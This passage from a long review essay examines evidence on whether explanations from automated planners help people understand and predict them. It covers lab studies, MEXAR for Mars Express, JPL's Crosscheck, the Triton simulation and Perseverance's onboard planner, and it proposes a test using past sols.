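The researchers removed people from the explanation group who asked no questions. They couldn't remove the equivalent people from the other group, because nobody in that group could ask questions.

Removing people who ask no questions from the explanation group can make explanations seem to help when they don't. Suppose explanations have no effect, and a quarter of the people in each group make little effort. These people score 50 on average and everyone else scores 70, so both groups average 65. If the people making little effort in the explanation group are also the ones who ask no questions, removing them raises that group's average to 70, while the other group's stays at 65.

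Eifler and colleagues also removed people from both groups who had not participated meaningfully, which should have reduced this bias. The benefit in the family and delivery tasks is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. Keeping everyone in their assigned group would have avoided the problem and measured the effect of offering explanations, which a mission team needs to know before adopting a tool that some operators may ignore.

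Eifler and Hoffmann ran a pilot with six planning researchers from Hoffmann's group. The three who could ask questions each scored 9 out of 14. Of the three who couldn't, two averaged 8.5 and the third gave up after five rounds. Including the third lowers their average to 7.3, so one participant accounts for most of the difference between the two groups.

### Do ratings match results?

People can find an explanation helpful even when it doesn't improve their performance. In the large study, participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including the rover task, where there was no significant gain.

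Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested their language-model system on 131 lay participants. Sixty-six people could ask questions in their own words and get conversational answers. The other 65 chose from fixed questions and got template answers. Both groups had 15 minutes to plan a family afternoon with 19 goals and a best possible score of 27.

The language-model group averaged 20.8 and the template group 20.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second found the best plan. Yet the language-model group rated its explanations significantly higher for helping to improve plans and for making the task easier.

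Given the study's size and how much scores varied within each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +1.8 points, so a big difference is unlikely. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind those available in late 2026, and a newer one might do better. The study compared two ways of giving explanations but didn't test whether either is better than none, because the researchers relied on the earlier finding that explanations of this kind help.

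Krarup and colleagues measured satisfaction directly. They asked 20 volunteers, including students, engineers and software developers, to imagine they worked in a warehouse and to question a plan for its robots. Everyone could suggest a change and see the resulting plan. For ten people, the software also highlighted the differences between the two plans and their costs. The other ten saw the plans side by side and had to find the differences themselves.

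Participants then rated statements about the explanations on a five-point satisfaction scale. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value of about 0.0000001 looks far too small for 20 people. It is consistent with a test that treats about 160 ratings, eight from each person, as independent. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

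The study gives some support for highlighting differences between plans, but it doesn't test whether contrastive explanations are better than none, because both groups received the alternative plan. The researchers also didn't track how participants' understanding changed. In written answers, people in the highlighting group said the comparisons were useful, but some wanted to know the logic behind particular actions, which this method can't provide.

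People may also want less detail than a full comparison gives them. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), participants simplified the problem when asked to explain why one plan was better than another. This finding is useful for designing explanations, but the study didn't test whether simplified explanations help the people who receive them.

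### MEXAR and the Mars Express downloads

Much earlier, researchers in Italy had studied how people use planning software built for a real spacecraft. The software, MEXAR, was a ground tool for Mars Express, the European Space Agency's Mars orbiter, which launched in June 2003. The spacecraft could point its instruments at Mars or send data to Earth, but not both at once, so it had to store its observations. Its memory was divided into separate stores, and when one filled up, new data overwrote the oldest. MEXAR scheduled downloads to prevent data loss and to get each observation's data to Earth quickly.

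In *User Interaction with an Automated Solver*, Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues (2004) say they wanted MEXAR to be a "glass box", the opposite of a black box. It showed the observations, the amount of data in each store and the planned downloads on matching timelines, beside a table similar to the spreadsheets that mission planners already used. The developers say the timelines were instrumental in convincing the agency's staff that the software was solving the right problem.

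The usability study had four participants, two doctoral students and two research programmers. All had experience with planning or scheduling software, but none was a mission planner. They thought aloud while they inspected a download problem, solved it with MEXAR and chose the best solution.

Participants liked the timelines and used the table to check details. They had more trouble choosing a solving method and its settings, because MEXAR described these poorly or not at all. Some picked settings at random. An operator who did this could still get a good schedule, but would have little idea why it was good or whether the same settings would work the next day.

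The study was a sensible way to find faults in the display, but it had no comparison group and didn't measure understanding or prediction. It also didn't test explanations of individual decisions, which MEXAR did not yet offer. Cortellessa and colleagues suggested adding explanations for communication periods when there was too much data to send.

### Asking for an explanation and benefiting from it

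Cortellessa and Cesta went on to study when people hand a scheduling problem over to software and when they prefer to work on it with the software. *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving* (Cortellessa and Cesta, 2005) reports that the effect of expertise on this choice depended on how hard the problem was, so we can't simply say that experts prefer control and beginners prefer automation.

Their results also support the idea that people ask for explanations more often after failing to solve a problem. The follow-up, *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems* (Cortellessa and Cesta, 2006), used methods from experimental psychology to study how people choose a strategy and use explanations, and how experts and non-experts differ in both.

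These experiments come closest to measuring trust, since people who hand a problem to the software are relying on it. But someone facing a very hard problem may use the automated solver because they can't solve it themselves, even if they doubt its answer.

Requests for explanations are even harder to interpret, because people who ask differ from people who don't. Suppose 100 people try to schedule a set of downloads. Fifty find the problem easy, never ask for an explanation and succeed 90% of the time. The other 50 get stuck and ask for one, and the explanation raises their success rate from 20% to 50%. The explanations help, yet the people who ask still do much worse than those who don't.

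The bias can also run the other way. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, people in the language-model group who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33). The answers may have helped them, but people who were trying harder would probably have asked more questions and scored higher anyway. The template group showed no such correlation, although its average score was almost the same.

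To measure whether explanations help operators, researchers have to decide at random who can get them and then compare everyone in the two groups. Counting how often operators open an explanation tool isn't enough, because they may open it often only because it is easy to reach or because the planner often produces confusing schedules.

### Judging whether a plan is right

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) used a mock search-and-rescue mission to study model reconciliation, which corrects a person's mistaken beliefs about a robot. Participants played a commander outside a building and judged plans for a robot inside it, including whether the plans were valid and optimal.

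Asking participants to judge a plan after reading an explanation tests whether they understand that plan. It is a more direct test than a satisfaction rating because each judgement can be right or wrong. But some of the plans have to be bad, because otherwise a participant who accepts every plan that comes with an explanation will get a perfect score.

Judging a plan correctly is also easier than predicting one. In the earlier spectrometer example, an operator who knows about the 40 minutes of preheating can see why the reading starts at 09:40. Knowing this should also help them predict when other readings will start, if the planner always schedules them as early as possible. If it sometimes schedules readings for a warmer part of the day instead, the operator also needs to know when it does that.

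### Predicting what an automated agent will do

Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a system's behaviour have used game-playing agents and classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories). In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal and colleagues had 120 people watch agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. People who received explanations that traced how an action contributed to the agent's goals predicted its behaviour better than people who received other kinds of explanation.

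Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) reported a less encouraging result in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. Their 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent play a simpler strategy game. One kind of explanation showed which parts of the game the agent paid most attention to, and another showed what kinds of reward the agent expected from each action. Participants saw one kind, both or neither.

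Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. But they also found the task much more mentally demanding, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. More information can therefore improve people's general understanding of an agent while making it harder to apply that understanding in a particular case.

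Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict how classifiers would respond to new inputs. They found clear improvements in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help.

The behaviour of a scheduler like Perseverance's could be easier or harder to predict than that of these agents. The agents learned their behaviour from data, and explanations of such systems are often approximate. Perseverance's scheduler follows rules that engineers can state exactly, so an explanation can be both accurate and general. But each activity's place depends on the activities scheduled before it, so an operator may have to work through dozens of placements to predict one start time. The experiments are good evidence that understanding, ratings and prediction don't always improve together, but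 little can be inferred from them about how much explanations would help with a scheduler.

#### What a test with a scheduler would need

Researchers could test directly whether explanations help people, without using a spacecraft. In one design, everyone studies the same practice sols, but only some people see explanations of the schedules. Another group learns only the general rule that the scheduler takes activities in priority order and starts each one as early as it can. Everyone then predicts the schedules for new sols, without explanations, before the scheduler runs.

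The group that learns the rule matters because the rule might help people more than many explanations of single decisions. The test should also include many activities that the scheduler drops or moves, so that people can't score well by predicting that nothing will change.

If explanations raise average accuracy from 70% to 80%, such a test would need about 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This assumes that each person makes 20 predictions and that people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten people per group, as in Krarup and colleagues' study, the chance would be only about one in three.

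### Would the results apply to mission operators?

The participants in these studies were mostly crowd workers, students and technical staff who had never planned a spacecraft's activities. Eifler and colleagues say NASA employees would have been ideal for the rover task but couldn't take part for administrative reasons. Explanations might help operators less, because they already know many of the constraints, or more, because an expert can connect a short message about heating or battery charge to the rest of the plan. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

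The tasks were also small. The rover task had 14 goals and preferences, whereas Perseverance's operators can send the planner up to 100 activities. The conflicts stayed the same throughout the task, but on a mission they might change.

Participants had a time limit, but they could concentrate on one problem and lost only a bonus if they did badly. An operator has to answer colleagues' questions and meet a fixed uplink time. An explanation that helps operators find a good plan quickly might therefore be more valuable than one that helps them find a slightly better plan after half an hour. In the rover task, explanations seemed to give people an early advantage, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.16 after nine minutes).

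Repeated use could matter more than any of this. About half of the participants in the large study did all three tasks, but each task was different. Operators use the same planner for months or years and see what it does with their plans. They may learn how it behaves without explanations, in which case explanations would help them less. A confusing display might also become useful with practice, so a short experiment could underestimate its value.

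The most important difference for prediction is whether people faced new cases. In the large study, participants worked on one problem for up to 30 minutes with explanations about that problem, and never had to solve a new version without them. Better scores therefore show that explanations can help people while they are available, but not that people learned something they could use on another problem.

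Participants in that study also mainly needed to learn which goals were compatible, which isn't enough to predict a scheduler like Perseverance's.

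## Did explanations improve mission operators' predictions?

Nobody knows, because no space mission appears to have published measurements of how well its operators predict an automated planner. JPL staff have reported that Crosscheck helps people repair plans, that operators worked well with prototype tools in a simulated mission to Triton, and that Perseverance's team came to trust its onboard planner. None of these reports compares operators' predictions with what the planner then did.

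### Crosscheck's weekly test sessions

While JPL was developing Crosscheck, its intended users, the science planners, tried it in weekly sessions. They created plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to find out why it had left out certain activities. Agrawal and colleagues report that feedback was positive and that users could usually tell what to change from the failure notes alone. The valid intervals gave them more context, such as how to adjust an activity's time window to suit its other constraints.

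Users had more trouble with the terminology. People with no background in scheduling didn't know what a "valid interval" was. To understand everything on the screen, they also had to know something about how Copilot works, including that it schedules activities in priority order. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that new users would need in-depth training before the landing.

This is decent evidence about plan repair because the intended users worked with the real scheduler. But the developers don't say how many people took part, how many failures they diagnosed or how often their repairs worked. Weekly practice may also have helped users improve as much as the notes did.

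The sessions provide less evidence that users' predictions improved, although the developers could easily have measured this. Someone who widens an image's time window expects the image to fit and probably expects everything else to stay in the plan. Copilot's next run shows whether they were right. Suppose users made 40 such repairs and the image fit in 36 of them. If it pushed out another activity in six of those 36, the repairs got the image into the plan 90% of the time, but users were right about the whole plan only 75% of the time.

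### The Triton simulation

In 2021, Castano and colleagues described a three-day simulation they had used to test their designs for deep-space operations. Six people played scientists, engineers and planners on the imaginary Neptune mission. Four worked on JPL flight projects. The other two, a scientist and the "autonomy engineer", belonged to the project team and already knew the scenario. The tools were click-through mock-ups, so a facilitator operated them at the participants' request.

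Participants learned that the spacecraft had spotted an unexpected plume on Triton. They had to plan a follow-up observation, which conflicted with the existing plan and would happen only if the spacecraft's software found the plume still active. In the downlink session, they found that the spacecraft had imaged the plume. But its camera had reset during the flyby, and of the features already in the plan, it had imaged only the one with lower priority. The researchers had added the reset to see how it affected participants' trust.

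The most useful findings were about how people used the forecasts. At first, participants saw only rough estimates of what the spacecraft would achieve, and they debated which of three observations to favour because they assumed it couldn't make them all. Later they saw 10,000 simulated outcomes, and the spacecraft made all three observations in 2% of them. One scientist pointed out that a team on a real mission might have argued for a month before finding this out. A 2% chance probably wouldn't have settled the argument, but the team could have looked for ways to increase it. Castano and colleagues decided to offer more detailed simulations earlier.

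Probabilities also changed the negotiations. When one scientist agreed to add a new observation, the estimated chance that the scientist's original observation would happen fell from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that the change had compromised the original observation, although it was still likely. The group then discussed compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. Participants took the figures seriously, but the study couldn't test whether the 70% estimate was accurate because it didn't involve a real spacecraft.

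Participants mostly used timelines and paid less attention to a diagram of how the tasks were connected. The autonomy engineer did nearly all of the analysis with the timeline, warning messages and a plot of resources. This is a reasonable argument for putting timelines first, although the engineer was on the project team. Castano and colleagues think more complicated plans may also need the diagram.

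The autonomy engineer also said that the highest-priority activities would almost certainly happen and the lowest would almost certainly not, but nobody could be sure where the cutoff would fall. If that is right, operators could predict many activities from the ranking alone, and explanations would be most useful for activities near the cutoff. But operators could not have predicted from the ranking that a camera reset would make them lose the more important of two features.

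The researchers analysed recordings of the sessions and the participants' journals by grouping similar comments into themes. This is a good way to find faults in a design, but it doesn't produce a score for understanding or prediction. They don't report describing the camera reset and asking everyone to predict which features the spacecraft would still image, although they could have done this before revealing the answer.

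#### Was there a second simulation?

In 2021, Castano and colleagues called their findings preliminary and reported only that participants generally completed their tasks. In 2023, they went further and wrote that a simulation had shown that operators could command an autonomous spacecraft effectively and "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions".

It is safer not to count the stronger claim as independent confirmation of the 2021 findings, because it may rest on the same simulation. Two details in the 2023 paper could suggest a second one. It describes operators managing a tour of Neptune and Triton "across multiple flybys", whereas the 2021 study used a single scenario of mapping Triton, and it mentions early "user studies" in the plural. But both papers describe a simulation lasting several days with mock-ups of the tools, and "multiple flybys" may refer to the imaginary tour rather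 than the exercise. The 2023 paper doesn't give the simulation's date or number of participants, and it refers readers to a separate paper by Rossi and colleagues for the details.

Either way, the claim is about interpreting decisions the planner has already made. Operators can also be confident in a wrong interpretation, and the 2023 paper doesn't report how often their interpretations were correct.

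### Simple Planner's rollout

Perseverance's operators have far more experience with an onboard planner than anyone could gain in a simulation. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the mission prepared them. In July 2023, more than 150 staff took part in "Flight School", a course of seven live sessions with over ten hours of material. Between April and September, teams also practised planning with the new ground tools.

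In August, the mission held a full rehearsal. Staff planned a sol, ran the plan on a test rover on Earth and used the results to plan the next sol. One aim was for staff to understand what the planner does on the rover and how to interpret the data it sends back. Waldram marks this aim as met, but doesn't explain how anyone checked.

When the onboard planner entered regular use that October, the team also had an expert in the room, the OBP Chair, for about six months. Waldram says this helped people trained in the old method adapt to the new one.

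The planner has been used heavily since then:

| Date | Plans | Sols covered | Activities run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 |
| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | Over 12,000 |

The first row comes from Waldram and the other two from Chien's 2025 talk and Chien's abstract for the October 2026 conference.

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, of which 25 (about 16%) were related to Simple Planner. Waldram counted broadly, including problems with anything new in operations. None of the 25 anomalies made the team stop using Simple Planner. The mission has gone back to fixed command sequences only in special cases, such as software updates and solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

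Chien argues that the small number of anomalies validates the operators' trust. That number is good evidence that the planner is reliable, but not that operators can predict what it will do. If a drive starts 20 minutes earlier than an operator expected, the operator's prediction was wrong, but there is no reason to file a report. Conversely, a flaw in the heating data can lead to a report even if the operator knows exactly how the planner will respond to that data. Some of the 25 reports probably reflect wrong expectations, since Waldram describes one group of them as "mostly learning", but there is no count of the expectations that turned out to be right.

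The team's continued use of the planner is stronger evidence of trust than a questionnaire would be. But Hazelrig and colleagues say that unfamiliar kinds of failure can shake experienced operators' confidence, and that people tolerate the helplessness this causes only because the planner's benefits are so great. This suggests that operators kept relying on the planner even when they struggled to understand its failures.

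Planning has also become faster. Hazelrig and colleagues reported in March 2025 that preparing a single-sol plan took less than six hours on average, about an hour less than at the rollout. Better understanding may have contributed, but so may practice and software improvements.

### Why these figures can't isolate the effect of explanations

Too many things changed at once during the mission to isolate the effect of explanations on operators' predictions. Operators received the training, the resident expert and new displays at about the same time as the onboard planner itself. The restrictions of the first release, SP1, also made the planner easier to predict, whether or not anyone understood an explanation. Crosscheck had been in use since 2021, so the October 2023 rollout doesn't allow a comparison of operators before and after they had it.

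The timing of later changes makes it harder to tell whether explanations improved operators' predictions. The expert's role ended around April 2024, and the last capabilities the mission wanted were available by May. If operators' predictions had become worse that summer, the cause could have been the loss of the expert or the planner's greater freedom. An improvement might have come from operators' several more months of experience.

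The operations team also changed. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, reducing it by 53.2%. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of those who left. A smaller team with some new members may have predicted the planner's decisions less well even if the explanations had improved.

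JPL intended the planner to be predictable. Connell and colleagues list "reasonable predictability" of what happens on the rover among their aims for the ground software, and say that Copilot, Crosscheck, SSim and the SP Dashboard contribute to it. But JPL's accounts don't include how often operators' predictions were right. The closest figures are the nine-in-ten rule for start times and the 96% of optional activities that ran, and neither includes what operators had expected.

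### A test using past sols

JPL could test operators' predictions without putting the rover at risk, because it has records of hundreds of sols. Each record includes the plan the team approved and the as-run plan, which researchers could use to check the predictions. They should use sols from after May 2024, because SP1's restrictions made the order of activities too easy to guess in earlier sols. Operators should not predict sols they worked on.

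The test could have three stages:

1. Every operator forecasts ten sols without seeing any explanations.
2. Researchers randomly divide the operators into two groups, and both groups study the same practice sols for the same length of time. One group sees the plans and what happened. The other also sees explanations of why the planner placed, moved or dropped activities.
3. Everyone forecasts ten new sols, again without explanations.

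The researchers then compare how much each group improved. Both groups get the same practice, and random assignment should balance their earlier training and experience. The explanations in the second stage would have to cover the planner's decisions on Mars, but Crosscheck normally covers the ground schedule. Agrawal and colleagues expected Crosscheck could also analyse a record of what happened on the rover, so JPL might be able to adapt it.

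For each test sol, operators would receive the plan, Copilot's schedule and the conditions on Mars, such as when the drive ended, how long heating took and how much charge the battery had. Without those conditions, the test would partly measure how well people guess the length of a drive, which explanations of the planner can't improve. Operators would then predict whether each remaining activity runs and when it starts. They would also rate their confidence in each answer, so researchers could check whether confident answers were usually right.

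#### Scoring one forecast

In this invented example, Copilot expected a drive to end at 13:00, but it ended at 13:20. Four activities remain, and all of them need the camera mast. None can run during a relay pass from 13:50 to 14:10. In scheduling order, they are:

- a panorama (40 minutes)
- a rock image (20 minutes)
- a film of dust devils (30 minutes, to start between 13:30 and 14:30)
- a sky image (10 minutes)

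Heating and energy are not a problem, and the planner starts each activity as early as it can.

| Activity | Copilot's schedule | Operator's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 13:00 | 14:10 | 14:10 |
| Rock image | 14:10 | 14:50 | 13:20 |
| Film | 14:30 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Sky image | 13:40 | 13:20 | 13:40 |

The late drive leaves only 30 minutes before the relay pass, so the panorama has to wait until 14:10. The planner then puts the rock image in the gap before the pass, which leaves too little time there for the film. By the time the panorama ends at 14:50, it is too late to start the film. The sky image fits into the last ten minutes before the pass.

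Researchers can score the forecast in three ways and compare it with Copilot's schedule:

| Measure | Copilot's schedule | Operator's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whether activities run | 3 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |
| Order of each pair that ran | 0 of 3 correct | 1 of 3 correct |
| Average error in start time | 40 minutes | 37 minutes |

The operator correctly predicted that the panorama would be late and that the planner would drop the film, but placed the rock image after the panorama, probably because it comes later in the scheduling order. The planner can still give the rock image an earlier time if there is a gap. A score based only on which activities ran would not have shown this misunderstanding.

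To score predictions fairly, researchers should count only pairs of activities whose order the constraints leave open, since anyone can see from the plan that an image has to follow a drive. If an operator predicts that an activity will be dropped but it runs, researchers should record a fixed timing error, such as two hours. Otherwise operators could improve their timing scores by predicting that the activities whose timing is hardest to predict won't run.

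The test should also include many sols on which the planner dropped or reordered activities, because on typical sols so many optional activities run that explanations could do little to improve the score. Researchers should report separately how many of the dropped activities operators identified, and compare operators' predicted start times with those from the rule that every activity starts as early as its constraints allow.

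#### How many operators would it take?

If each sol has six activities to predict, each operator makes 60 forecasts in the first stage and 60 in the third. With about 11 operators in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an extra ten-percentage-point improvement in forecasts of which activities run. This assumes that operators start at about 70% accuracy and that their forecasts are independent. But one mistake early in a sol may spoil several later forecasts, so 20 operators per group would be safer. The first stage reduces the number of operators needed because researchers can compare each operator's later score with their earlier one.

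At ten minutes per sol plus an hour of practice, the test would take each operator less than four and a half hours, under half the time Flight School took. Finding enough people would be harder. New staff would be ideal because they have not worked on any of the past sols, but judging by Maimone and colleagues' figures, only about ten people joined the robotic operations team as replacements in 15 months. JPL would probably have to include science planners and engineers from other teams, with a mix of experience in each group.

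Operators may not need to predict the planner unaided, because they can run SSim. A further round could therefore let everyone use SSim's forecast while predicting what happened on Mars. Explanations might still help them recognise when the simulation was likely to be wrong, for example because it had underestimated the battery's charge. If the explanations made no difference in that round, JPL might do better to work on reconciling its three power models.
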